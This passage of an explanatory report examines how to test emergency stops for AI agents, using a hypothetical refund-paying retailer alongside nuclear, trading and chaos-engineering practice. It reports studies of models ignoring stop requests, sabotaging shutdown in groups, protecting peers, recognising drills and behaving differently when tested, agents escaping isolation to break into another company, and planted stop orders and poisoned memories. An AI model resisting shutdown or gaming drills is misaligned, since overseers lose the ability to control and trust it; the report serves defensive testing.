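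The NRC's final letter to operators, *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements* (1993), describes most testing during operation as important and states that only a small fraction of the test intervals warranted relaxation. Operators could choose whether to adopt the changes. A few months later, the head of the NRC's research office compared the calculations with the staff's judgements in *Research Information Letter* (Beckjord, 1994). For the steam-valve example, Beckjord puts the best interval at about two months, with little disadvantage in going slightly longer, and calls this consistent with the three months the staff had chosen.

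The larger change came when plants began to set test intervals themselves. A notice in the Federal Register (2009) offered all types of US reactor a standard way to move most time-based test frequencies out of the plant's NRC-approved specifications and into a programme that the plant controls. By 2018, more than 80% of operating plants had adopted the programme and together they had made more than 270 changes, according to NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*. NEI is the industry's association and welcomed the flexibility, and its figures don't show whether plants became safer.

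However, an inspection procedure that the regulator issued in May (NRC, 2026) tells inspectors to consider reviewing tests whose frequency a plant has changed in this way. Operators elsewhere have made similar reviews. *Risk-Informed Optimization of Surveillance Test Intervals* (Sirén and Jänkälä, 2016) describes one at the Loviisa plant in Finland.

Calculating the harm a test does requires a record of what went wrong during earlier tests. The nuclear industry had such a record because plants reported unplanned shutdowns to the regulator. A company that runs stop drills on its AI agents could start one with its first drill, noting every refund the drill delayed or duplicated.

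### Stops in financial markets

Rules for financial markets come closer to the retailer's problem, because they cover how to stop software that sends orders. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets where they trade. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is behind each order. Without that information, it would have to cancel everything or guess which orders to cancel. The kill function can't cancel trades that have already gone through, much as a stop at the retailer can't recall refunds that have already reached a customer's bank.

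Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), whose UK version the FCA reproduces, requires a firm to set out how it will test a trading system before deploying or substantially updating it. Under Article 9, the European Commission also requires the firm to assess and validate its systems every year and write a report. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, audit the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. A self-assessment template from the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, includes an entry for kill functionality.

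The yearly assessment includes a stress test, in which the firm checks that its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, can handle heavier order flows or a market under stress. Firms must run the test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months, without affecting live trading. Testing at high volume is useful because a firm is most likely to need its kill function when it is sending far more orders than usual, as happened at Knight Capital. But the rules set no target for the probability of failure on demand, so a firm can comply every year without estimating how often its kill function would fail.

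The US stock exchanges share circuit breakers that stop the whole market. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading pauses for 15 minutes. It pauses again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The pauses at 7% and 13% apply only before 3:25 p.m. These circuit breakers were triggered on four days in March 2020. An earlier version had halted the market on only one day, in October 1997.

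Because real halts are so rare, the exchanges rely on scheduled industry-wide tests. Their rules require certain important trading firms to take part in at least one a year. Each firm then attests that it is able, or has attempted, to receive and process the halt message, the resume message and the related market data. It also attests to sending orders in its usual way after a halt. The test covers the restart as well as the stop, and it includes the separate companies that must all act on the same halt message. The retailer, its cloud company and its bank could hold a similar joint test.

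The wording "has attempted" covers a firm that took part but failed to process a message. Such a firm is expected to tell the exchange which message it could not process. This gives the exchanges a list of faults to fix, but a firm's attestation alone is weak evidence that its systems would halt.

### What a run of passes proves

Proof tests also produce runs of successes, and people tend to read too much into them. Suppose a stop fails with a constant probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long run of passes is unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

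p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes in a row, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n. A single pass, which is all that many organisations have, rules out almost no failure rates. The four market halts of March 2020 all took effect, but four successes alone are statistically compatible with a mechanism that fails half the time. The retailer would need about 300 drills without a failure to support a claim that a stop fails in less than 1% of demands. One failure in those 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

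The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, so a stop that has passed 30 tests may well fail far less often than 9.5% of the time, but 30 passes are too few to show it. At one test a year, a single valve would take 300 years to reach 300 passes, so instead of relying on its passes alone, plants combine the records of many similar valves and add what they know about how the valves fail.

Two cases from the NRC's 1993 papers show how much that knowledge matters. At San Onofre in California, Southern California Edison tested a system that sprays water inside the reactor building in an accident by blowing air through its nozzles. The system passed in 1980, 1983 and 1988. In 1991, the company found seven nozzles blocked with sodium silicate. The likely source was a sodium silicate coating that workers had applied to the inside of the steel pipes in 1977, before all three tests.

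The NRC still recommended doubling the interval for this test, from five years to ten, at plants with the more common stainless-steel pipes. Plants with carbon-steel pipes, like San Onofre's, had to justify any change. For the NRC, pipe material was a better indicator of the risk of a blockage than the number of passed tests.

At the McGuire plant in North Carolina, Duke Power asked for less frequent tests of the doors to a chamber full of ice, which would condense steam in an accident. It had tested the doors of two reactors for six years without a failure. It also argued that the design prevented condensation from freezing on the doors, a common cause of sticking. The NRC allowed other operators to use the same approach if they could justify it for their own plants.

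A count of passes is also weaker evidence if the tests resemble one another, as Cloudflare found with its kill switch. If the retailer runs all 30 drills on quiet Tuesday mornings, the 9.5% bound applies only to those conditions. The drills provide little evidence about a Friday night in December when the payment queue is full and an inexperienced manager is on duty. Thirty drills within an hour would be even weaker evidence, and may amount to little more than one test, because they would share the same servers, staff and software version. The formula is valid only for independent tests.

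### Two stops with one fault

An operator who doubts one stop may add another. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 0.01%. This hundredfold improvement depends on the two stops having nothing in common.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safety mechanisms. A simple way to allow for this with two stops is to assume that a fixed share of each stop's faults, called the beta factor, disables both. If each stop fails on 1% of demands and a tenth of the faults are shared, a shared fault disables both stops on 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of demands. Separate faults that happen to coincide add another 0.008%. Both stops therefore fail on about 0.1% of demands, roughly ten times the 0.01% expected if they were independent. A third stop with the same shared faults would barely help, since the 0.1% would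 remain.

If the retailer's staff use the same administration console to revoke credentials and cut network connections, they lose both stops when they can't log in. The Deepwater Horizon's cables and hydraulic line probably failed together in a similar way. Testing each of the retailer's stops separately every month could produce two excellent records without revealing the shared login. To find such weaknesses, testers have to trace what both stops depend on, then switch off each shared part and try both stops again.

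Nuclear operators test duplicate instrument channels at staggered times, instead of all on the same day, to find shared faults sooner. If two devices are each tested yearly, six months apart, a shared fault that the tests can detect will be found within six months instead of twelve. Operators also treat a failure in one device as a reason to suspect the others. Under the NRC's model requirements, when friction or a mechanical obstruction keeps a boiling-water reactor's control rod from moving, the crew has 24 hours to test the other withdrawn rods.

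If a diesel generator at a nuclear plant breaks down, the crew has eight hours to test the remaining ones, unless it can show that they could not have the same fault. The NRC had previously required the tests to be repeated every eight hours, but later required only one. A company that finds one agent still running after a stop could likewise check all the others that day.

### When the software changes every week

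All these calculations assume that the stop and the system it controls stay much the same between tests. A valve roughly meets this assumption because it rusts and wears at a fairly steady rate, but software faults usually appear when something changes. IEC 61508 uses failure rates for random hardware failures. To prevent systematic failures, such as design errors, it sets requirements for how people specify, build and check the system. Most of the ways an agent's stop can break are systematic.

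The formula λT/2 can therefore mislead, because the number of changes matters more than the number of hours. Suppose the retailer changes its agents every week, and each change has a 2% chance of breaking the stop without anyone noticing. With one test a year, the stop has about a 65% chance of being broken by the time of the test, and the average probability over the year is about 39%. If the retailer tests within a day of every change and repairs any fault immediately, that average falls below 0.3%. The 2% is invented, but the comparison holds for any small figure. A yearly self-assessment suits equipment that changes slowly, but a rule like Article 5, which ties testing to updates, is a better fit for weekly releases.

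Frequent changes also limit how many passes count. If the retailer runs one drill a day and releases new software every Monday, no version collects more than seven passes, and the 95% bound never falls below about 35%. The retailer could count earlier passes too, by arguing that Monday's change didn't touch anything the stop relies on. That argument is about the design and will sometimes be correct, but someone who knows the system has to check it for each release.

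The calculations also assume that an emergency is equally likely whether or not the stop is working. In software, one update can both make the agents misbehave and break the stop. For example, a new payment tool might cause the retailer's agents to issue false refunds and also keep its own copy of their credentials, which the stop does not revoke. The stop would then fail when the retailer needed it. Its average reliability over the year would still look good, because the average would include thousands of hours in which nobody needed a stop.

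A passed test can prove less about an AI agent than about a valve, because an agent may adapt its behaviour to the test. A valve behaves the same way in a proof test as in an emergency, apart from differences in pressure, temperature and flow that engineers can measure. If an agent can recognise a drill and cooperates only then, 300 passes support a failure rate below 1% in drills but provide no evidence about emergencies. Running more drills of the same kind would not help.

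Even without any strategy, agents that run on the same model may fail together. Perez describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to attack computer systems. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and set up a message board. Seven hundred of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Counting those agents as 1,200 independent trials would have been badly wrong. Likewise, if all 500 of the retailer's agents stop on command in a drill, the result is closer to one pass than to 500, because the agents share a model, a harness and any fault that might keep them running.

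## Which parts of a deployed AI system must a stop test cover?

If all 500 refund agents reply "stopped" in a drill, the retailer has tested only the model. Refunds can still go out through other parts of the system. A refund that an agent requested a minute earlier may be waiting in a queue, a helper program may be halfway through a list of customers, and the payment service may still accept the agents' keys. The table lists nine places where work can continue after a stop order, in order from the model out to the customer's bank.

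| Layer | What "stopped" means | How the retailer could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's response | The model requests no further actions | Read what each agent wrote after the order and look for new refund requests |
| The harness | The software carries out no further requests | List the programs still running on every machine, at both hosting companies |
| Tool credentials | Every account and tool refuses the agent | Send a dummy refund with an agent's old key and check that it fails |
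| The service that runs the model | The service answers no more requests from these agents | Watch the provider's usage count for the agents' account |
| Sub-agents | Everything an agent started or handed over has ended | Compare the agents still running with a record of which agent started which |
| Queued and scheduled jobs | Nothing runs later | Inspect the queue, then wait until the next scheduled run has passed |
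| Saved instructions | No note, memory or setting can restart the work | Start an agent from its saved memory with no permissions and watch what it attempts |
| Copies run by others | Outside agents cannot act on the retailer's systems | Try to reach the refund system from an outside account |
| Effects already sent out | Someone has accounted for every payment | Match the retailer's records against the bank's |

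### What models do when told to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measures how the model itself responds to a stop request. The researchers took recordings of agents doing software work, cut each one off partway and inserted a request to stop. They then gave each shortened recording to a model as if the model were the agent in the middle of that job. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, a code that only the real operator can produce. Seven models each received six different requests at ten points in each of 150 tasks or recorded sessions, a total of 63,000 tests.

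When the models could check the signature, they failed to stop, on average, in 0.8% of tests based on bug-fixing tasks, 1.4% of those based on real developers' sessions and 3.6% of those based on command-line jobs. The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three sets, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on the command-line jobs.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which the request arrived as plain text that the model had no way to check. In a third set, they planted a stop request inside a file or query result that the agent read as part of its job. An agent should ignore such a request, because anybody could have written it. These are the results for the command-line jobs:

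| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, plain text | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

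Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for the operator mostly stopped for planted requests too. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well at both stopping for the operator and ignoring planted requests, though 32 planted requests per model is a small sample. The retailer's agents read customer messages all day, so its test should include false stop orders as well as real ones.

The wording and timing of the order also matter. On the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to stop for 18.2% of plain "stop now" requests, compared with 6.1% of requests overall. On the bug-fixing tasks, the failure rate for all models rose from 0.3% near the start of a job to 1.2% near the end, and many of the later responses described the work as almost done. On the command-line jobs, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9% over the course of a job, largely because fewer of its responses called the request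 suspicious. A drill that always sends the same message to idle agents would miss these differences.

The retailer has to check what each agent does after the stop order, because searching the replies for refusals would miss most of the agents that carry on. In the plain-text tests, 77% of the responses that failed to stop contained no refusal or request for delay, and the model continued its task. A successful signature check did not guarantee a stop, since 60.8% of the failures on the developers' sessions came after the model had received confirmation that the order was genuine.

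These rates come from software work, so they may not apply to refunds. The tests blocked any commands the models issued, so a reply that counted as a stop doesn't show that any program ended. Biyani and colleagues also didn't test whether an agent would try to keep the operator from sending the order.

### Cutting an agent off from outside

The remaining layers don't depend on what the model writes. The harness is the closest of these to the model. Shutting it down may not stop everything the agent started, because an agent can launch a separate program that keeps running. Some harnesses do much more than pass on requests. OpenClaw, the open-source harness examined in *Agents of Chaos*, gives agents lasting memory, a scheduler and messaging channels, so a tester has to check several layers of the table inside one product.

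Revoking credentials works even if the tester has missed a running program, as long as that program needs those credentials. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests asking how long it would take to change every credential, human and non-human, and when the organisation last did so for real. The answer depends partly on who shares each key. If all 500 refund agents use one key, the retailer can't stop 20 of them without stopping the rest. If the clerks' software uses it too, revoking it also stops the clerks who are meant to take over. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to give each agent workload its own identity so they can revoke its access separately.

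Some credentials expire automatically, for instance at the end of a night shift. Tsipursky recommends such time limits and wants any delegated task to inherit them, but he also wants testers to revoke access before the credentials expire. A test that ran past the end of the shift might show only that the credentials had expired, not that revocation worked. A service may also keep accepting revoked credentials for a while, so the tester has to keep trying them until the service rejects them.

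An operator can also cut the link to the service that runs the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists this as an emergency control in a blog post of 20 August 2026, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as interim guidance, with formal guidance to follow. The NCSC also recommends making each action attributable to a particular system or user, CIR Magazine reports. If a refund goes out after the stop, a tester needs that information to find out which agent sent it.

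An agent cut off from its model cannot choose new actions, but the harness may still carry out requests the model made before the link went down. Some harnesses also switch to a second provider when the first stops responding. If the retailer's harness did this, the first provider's usage count would drop to zero while the agents kept working. The test should therefore count refunds as well as calls to the model.

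### Work that outlives the agent

Many agents hand part of their work to other agents. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely. At the retailer, a refund agent might ask a helper agent to process the returns from one warehouse. If the helper has its own credentials and nobody recorded that the refund agent started it, a stop that works from a list of the 500 refund agents will miss it.

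Queues and schedules delay the evidence of whether a stop worked. Suppose the retailer's software collects small refunds during the day and sends them to the bank at two in the morning. A stop at six in the evening could look complete for eight hours and then fail. The tester can inspect the schedule at once, but has to wait until after two to be sure that nothing goes out. Holding the queued refunds is better than deleting them, since many are owed to customers who returned something.

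Saved instructions can take even longer to cause trouble. Techno-Science's *Diese KI-Agenten erkennen die Falle … und tappen trotzdem hinein* describes an experiment in which researchers put 80 agents into eight small virtual worlds for 16 days and tried to deceive them. Some agents stored malicious material in their memories, and in one case agents reopened a stored address about 46 hours later. Anyone checking right after the attack would have thought the problem was over. The researchers did not stop the agents, but a stored note could also survive a shutdown and take effect when the agent restarts. The retailer should read what its agents have saved before restarting them, and keep watching them for some days afterwards.

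### Other people's agents and money already sent

A stop at the retailer doesn't affect copies of the same model that other companies run. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today". He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out of their systems. The retailer can test whether it keeps outside agents out by trying to reach the refund system from an outside account. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park tried to halt other people's agents by placing text on web pages that the agents would read. This worked only some of the time, and each text also halted agents doing legitimate work.

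No other layer can affect payments that have already gone out. Gulf News points out that halting further changes to customer records doesn't correct the earlier ones either. This layer counts as stopped only when someone knows what happened to each payment and has recalled those the bank can still cancel. The retailer's own records are weak evidence of what happened because the agents wrote many of them. If the retailer's bank holds payments for ten minutes before releasing them, as many as 1,200 refunds may still be recallable when the stop takes effect. A drill should measure how many of these refunds staff recall in time.

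### Shutting down in the right order

The layers depend on one another, so the order in which an operator stops them can matter. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes a procedure called coordinated shutdown. While the agents run, the system logs all the work each one starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions that work uses. The agents can't edit this log. When a stop is triggered, a shutdown controller uses the log to find the related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and settings that could start the work again. If other agents have already acted on those instructions, the controller may have to stop their work too.

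Stopping an agent can also trigger other programs. Lu gives the example of a program that expects a regular signal from the agent and starts a task when the signal ceases. The controller has to disable that task before it stops the agent. The retailer's program for restarting crashed agents looks harmless but poses a similar problem. It can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop, so it would also restart an agent that was stopped on purpose. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops, so the retailer needs to have clerks ready.

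An independent verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, and records what it checked and what it could not settle. Neither the agents nor the software that carried out the shutdown can change the verifier's criteria or records. The verifier can be fairly simple, because checking whether a process is still running is much easier than doing the agent's job. In an emergency, it runs only after the stop, so that checking doesn't delay the shutdown.

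Lu also describes where this can fail. If the record of tasks is incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right work. The other services must support cancelling tasks and revoking access. A shutdown can't necessarily undo what an agent has already done to another organisation's systems. The verifier's result covers only the conditions it checked, and any change to the relevant configuration requires a new check.

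Lu wrote the procedure for environments where developers evaluate AI systems, and reports no measurements of how well it works. An evaluation team can seal everything off and end the whole run if it has doubts. The retailer has customers waiting and a bank outside its control, so its record of tasks will probably have more gaps, and an unnecessary shutdown does it more harm.

Restarting the agents is a separate decision, for which Lu requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved material the agents will reuse. Three US agencies published similar voluntary advice on 16 October 2026, also for training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart agents. The agencies also want a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone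 tampers with it. The retailer should therefore also test whether the agents stop when the monitor that counts unmatched refunds stops reporting.

### Testing agents as a group

Homeland Security Newswire recommends a "stand-down drill" that tests agents as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. Agents would have to pass the drill before getting access to an organisation's systems. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) offers some support for this approach, using game theory to show that agents that each accept correction on their own can resist it as a group. The result does not show how often this happens.

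In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, models made decisions about their own shutdown with or without information about another agent. With that information, the share of self-preserving decisions rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Knecht and colleagues, covers more models and found interference with shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs and 8.4% of controls. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the agents had no task to finish and only had to explore their surroundings. The team chose this design to rule out the simple explanation that agents interfere with a shutdown because it would keep them from completing a task.

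Financial Express reports that interference became more common when there were more agents and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. It became less common when the agent facing shutdown was unfamiliar to the others. Forbidding interference reduced it but did not end it. Giving the agents a task unrelated to the shutdown nearly eliminated interference, but it rose again when the task triggered the shutdown.

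The effect of an unrelated task is fairly reassuring for the retailer, whose agents handle refunds. It is less reassuring if the retailer has another agent supervise them and shut them down, because that agent's task involves the shutdown. The retailer would have to test the supervisor as part of the group, with the same messaging channels and shared files the agents normally use.

### Does the model's answer matter if the outside controls work?

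One could argue that these percentages are irrelevant, since a payment service that refuses an agent's key blocks its refunds whatever the model replies. The model's behaviour also varies with the wording of the stop order and may change with the next model upgrade. Training a model to stop more readily may also make it easier for strangers to stop it. On this view, the retailer should spend its testing time on the outer layers and not rely on the model's agreement to stop.

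This is right about priorities, but it assumes that the outside controls reach everything. The retailer's stop misses the 40 agents at the second hosting company, which make about 576 refunds an hour. If those agents receive a stop request and fail to comply at Qwen's 11.7% rate, about five keep running and make roughly 67 refunds an hour. With a model that fails 0.3% of the time, probably none keep running. In either case, the model's compliance would prevent most or all of the harm that the outside control missed.

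The calculation is optimistic, however, because it assumes that the 40 agents are independent, although they share a model, and that the stop request reaches them. If the retailer sends stop requests to the same incomplete list of agents that it uses to revoke credentials, the 40 agents will neither receive the request nor lose their credentials. The model's compliance is a useful backup only if the request is sent another way, such as through a notice in the queue from which every agent takes its work.

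Compliance is also useful during the seconds or minutes before an outside control takes effect, and an agent that stops when asked can report which refund it was working on. A control is not really outside if another agent operates it. According to etailment, the sabotage study's results matter most where operators leave monitoring or shutdown to AI agents. The retailer therefore has reason to measure compliance, but it shouldn't treat a good score as evidence that the outside controls work.

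### When an agent can tell a drill from an emergency

Even an agent that recognises only some drills can distort a compliance score. Suppose it recognises a share r of all drills and always stops in those. In the rest it behaves as it would in an emergency, where it fails to stop with probability q. The drills then show a failure rate of

(1 − r) × q

If the agent recognises 90% of drills and would fail in 10% of emergencies, it fails only 1% of drills. Normally, 300 passes in a row would put the failure rate below 1%, but here they only put the failure rate in emergencies below 10%. With 30 passes, the upper limit is about 95%, which rules out almost nothing. The retailer doesn't know what share of drills the agent recognises, so it can't simply correct for this.

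Biyani and colleagues tried to measure how recognisable their tests were by having two other AI models read the transcripts and estimate the probability that each came from a test. Before the stop request, the bug-fixing and command-line tasks scored above 0.9 on average, and the real developers' sessions scored 0.43. Adding the shutdown exchange raised the developers' sessions to 0.79, so the stop request was itself a strong clue that a session was a test.

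The same judges gave transcripts from real use an average of 0.81, slightly above that 0.79, so tests made from developers' sessions looked no more like tests, on average, than ordinary work did. They were also harder to recognise when the request came late in the session. The retailer could build similar tests from recordings of its own refund work, but other models' guesses are only a rough guide to whether its agents would recognise such tests.

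An agent that recognises a test can behave worse in it than in real use, as well as better. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs, and that behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. A reply, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports that Google's Gemini model often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the set-up was a trick or a puzzle. A model that thinks a shutdown is part of a puzzle may resist it in a test but accept it in real use. The reply still treats the result as a legitimate concern, because developers can't be sure that their instructions cover every situation.

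In the sabotage study, interference fell considerably when the surroundings made shutdown look routine, according to etailment. A monthly drill announced as maintenance may therefore produce a better result than a real emergency, when the order is sudden and may look final. The retailer could use the same order for emergencies and for everyday stops, such as software updates. The agents would then find it harder to tell the two apart, although they might still recognize an emergency from an hour of strange refunds.

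Lu recommends silent monitoring, in which the monitor collects evidence through a one-way channel and never changes what the agent sees, so its findings can't tip the agent off. Lu accepts that an agent may still recognise that it is being watched, and concludes that the controls have to work even if the agent changes its behaviour to evade monitoring.

To test the controls outside the model, the retailer can replace the model with a short script that has a refund agent's access and keeps requesting dummy refunds whatever it is told. If the requests fail everywhere, the stop works against an agent that ignores it. The script also can't recognise a drill, as a model might. But it tries only the routes its author thought of, and a capable agent may find others. The Vanguard USA reports that the three US agencies therefore want both people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone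 relies on them. The agencies want this done only where an AI system that exceeded its instructions could not harm critical systems.

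## Should a stop be tested on the live system, and how is the harm kept small?

A script that ignores every order is a hard test of the controls outside the model, but the retailer still has to decide where to run it. The script can't hurt anyone on a copy of the refund system with invented customers and a pretend bank. Running it on the live system gives better evidence but can harm customers, because the order that stops the script may also stop the agents that are paying real refunds.

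### What a copy leaves out

Engineers build a copy of the live system from their records of servers, settings and accounts, and the stop often works from the same records. An agent that nobody recorded is then missing from both the copy and the stop's list of agents to halt. The test on the copy passes, while the unrecorded agent keeps paying refunds on the live system. A test on a copy could miss the 40 agents at the second hosting company for this reason.

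A test copy's configuration can differ from the live system's. At Knight Capital, one of eight servers lacked the new code, but a copy based on what the engineers believed was deployed would have had the code on all eight. Credentials and connected services can differ too. The bank's test service might refuse a revoked key at once, while its real service keeps accepting the key for several minutes.

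A test copy that runs fewer agents than the live system can hide a fault, even when everything else matches. Suppose the retailer's software revokes keys one at a time and takes half a second for each. Revoking every key takes ten seconds on a copy with 20 agents. On the live system, with 500 agents, it takes 250 seconds, and agents that still have their keys issue about 250 refunds in that time.

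Cutting off electricity is a physical example of a stop that can pass a laboratory test but fail on the live system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A test on a few laboratory machines with no backup supply would have shown them shutting down. Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop", partly because data centres have backup power.

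### What a live test can break

The obvious harm from a live test is to people who depend on the service. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji warn that a broader shutdown, such as disconnecting a data centre rather than one chip, may cause more collateral damage. They suggest looking for the least disruptive action that will halt the incident, which is a sensible rule for tests too.

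Gary Barlet of Illumio similarly says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the work that relies on it could be disrupted overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both men work for security vendors, and neither gives a measurement, but the retailer can work out its own exposure. With ten clerks standing in for all 500 agents, a ten-minute stop leaves 1,000 customers waiting.

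A test can also leave protection switched off. The usual example is Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the pumps feeding water to a reactor's steam generators stopped on 28 March 1979. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked the water. Physics Today quotes the presidential inquiry's Kemeny report on an operator who noticed that the pumps were running but missed two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The operators took eight minutes to realise that the valves were closed and open them. Running the plant with them closed violated its licence.

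Staff had closed those valves two days earlier to test the emergency pumps. The Kemeny inquiry thought they might have forgotten to reopen them, but could not establish this. Somebody might also have closed the valves by mistake after the test, or during the first minutes of the accident. The inquiry found that the eight-minute delay in opening them had no significant effect on the outcome, although it added to the operators' confusion. The accident is therefore weaker evidence against testing than it first appears. Still, a dated check of the valves by a second person straight after the test would at least have ruled out the possibility that staff forgot to reopen them.

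Attackers can also learn from a live test. Someone who has already broken into the retailer's network could watch a drill to find out which accounts can order a stop and how the order is sent. Anyone who can forge that order can shut down refunds. A drill can also hide an intrusion, since staff told to expect strange alarms for an hour may ignore a real one. Never testing the stop is a poor defence, because an intruder can probably learn much of this from configuration files. It is safer to require the same login for drills as for emergencies and to leave the alarms on throughout.

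### The test at Chernobyl

The most serious objection is that a test can start an accident. On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing a backup power source on reactor 4. If the plant lost outside power, the still-spinning turbine was supposed to keep pumps running until the diesel generators started. Earlier tests had given unsatisfactory results, according to an article in Nuclear Engineering International.

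*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how the staff departed from their test plan. They had planned to run the test with the reactor producing 700 megawatts of heat. Its power fell to 30 megawatts, for reasons that remain unclear, and they couldn't get it back to the planned level. They decided to go ahead at 200 megawatts. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods, and the reactor was highly unstable.

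The test began at 1:23:04 a.m., according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*. Thirty-six seconds later, somebody pressed the shutdown button, which sends the control rods into the core to absorb neutrons. Three seconds after that, alarms signalled that power was rising too fast.

The rods had a dangerous flaw that, in some conditions, made the emergency stop increase the reactor's power at first. A length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When a fully withdrawn rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel, and the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

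Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The pumps were slowing, which may have let more of the cooling water boil, and in this reactor extra steam could raise the power. The rods may have started the surge or made an existing one worse. The IAEA review calls inserting them "probably a decisive contributory factor", but argues that the exact sequence matters less than the fact that such a flaw existed and could have caused the accident.

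Engineers had already measured the effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. A later Soviet commission found that they had also measured it that winter during the start-up of Chernobyl's reactor 4. The chief designer told the other plants about it and said he would change the design, but he did not. Proposed limits on how far operators could withdraw the rods never took effect either. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

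Tests on real reactors found the flaw two and a half years before the accident, but the industry failed to act on the results. The Soviet commission said the 1986 test was needed only because nobody had properly tested this emergency mode before reactors of the series entered commercial service. Chernobyl is a strong argument against improvising a test on a running system, but it also shows the value of testing the real system before anyone depends on it.

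Citing the staff's decision to continue at 200 megawatts, the review says that a test that cannot go as planned should stop while people evaluate any change through a process they prepared beforehand. Critics also pointed out that the test programme specified no safety measures. The article in Nuclear Engineering International, which defends the test, concedes that the programme's section on safety measures "did look blank" but says staff had taken all the necessary measures.

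Plant staff had also blocked the emergency cooling system for the test, with the chief engineer's permission. It stayed blocked for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power, which was not part of the test. In the review's view, this did not affect the accident but was a sign of how lightly staff treated the plant's protection. Operators could disable some safety systems by connecting wires to accessible terminals. After the accident, Soviet plants introduced a two-key system for bypassing the emergency protection.

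### Causing failures on purpose

Some software companies deliberately break parts of their live systems, a practice Netflix made well known as chaos engineering. Around 2010, Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in its live system. It runs during working hours, when engineers are available to fix any problems it causes. A later exercise, Chaos Kong, simulates the loss of a whole region of Amazon's cloud, where Netflix runs its service.

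Engineers running this kind of experiment choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos that viewers start each second, and predict that it will hold steady when something fails. In a more refined version, they send a small share of viewers to servers where they have caused the failure and a similar share to unaffected servers, then compare the two groups. They end the experiment if the first group does noticeably worse.

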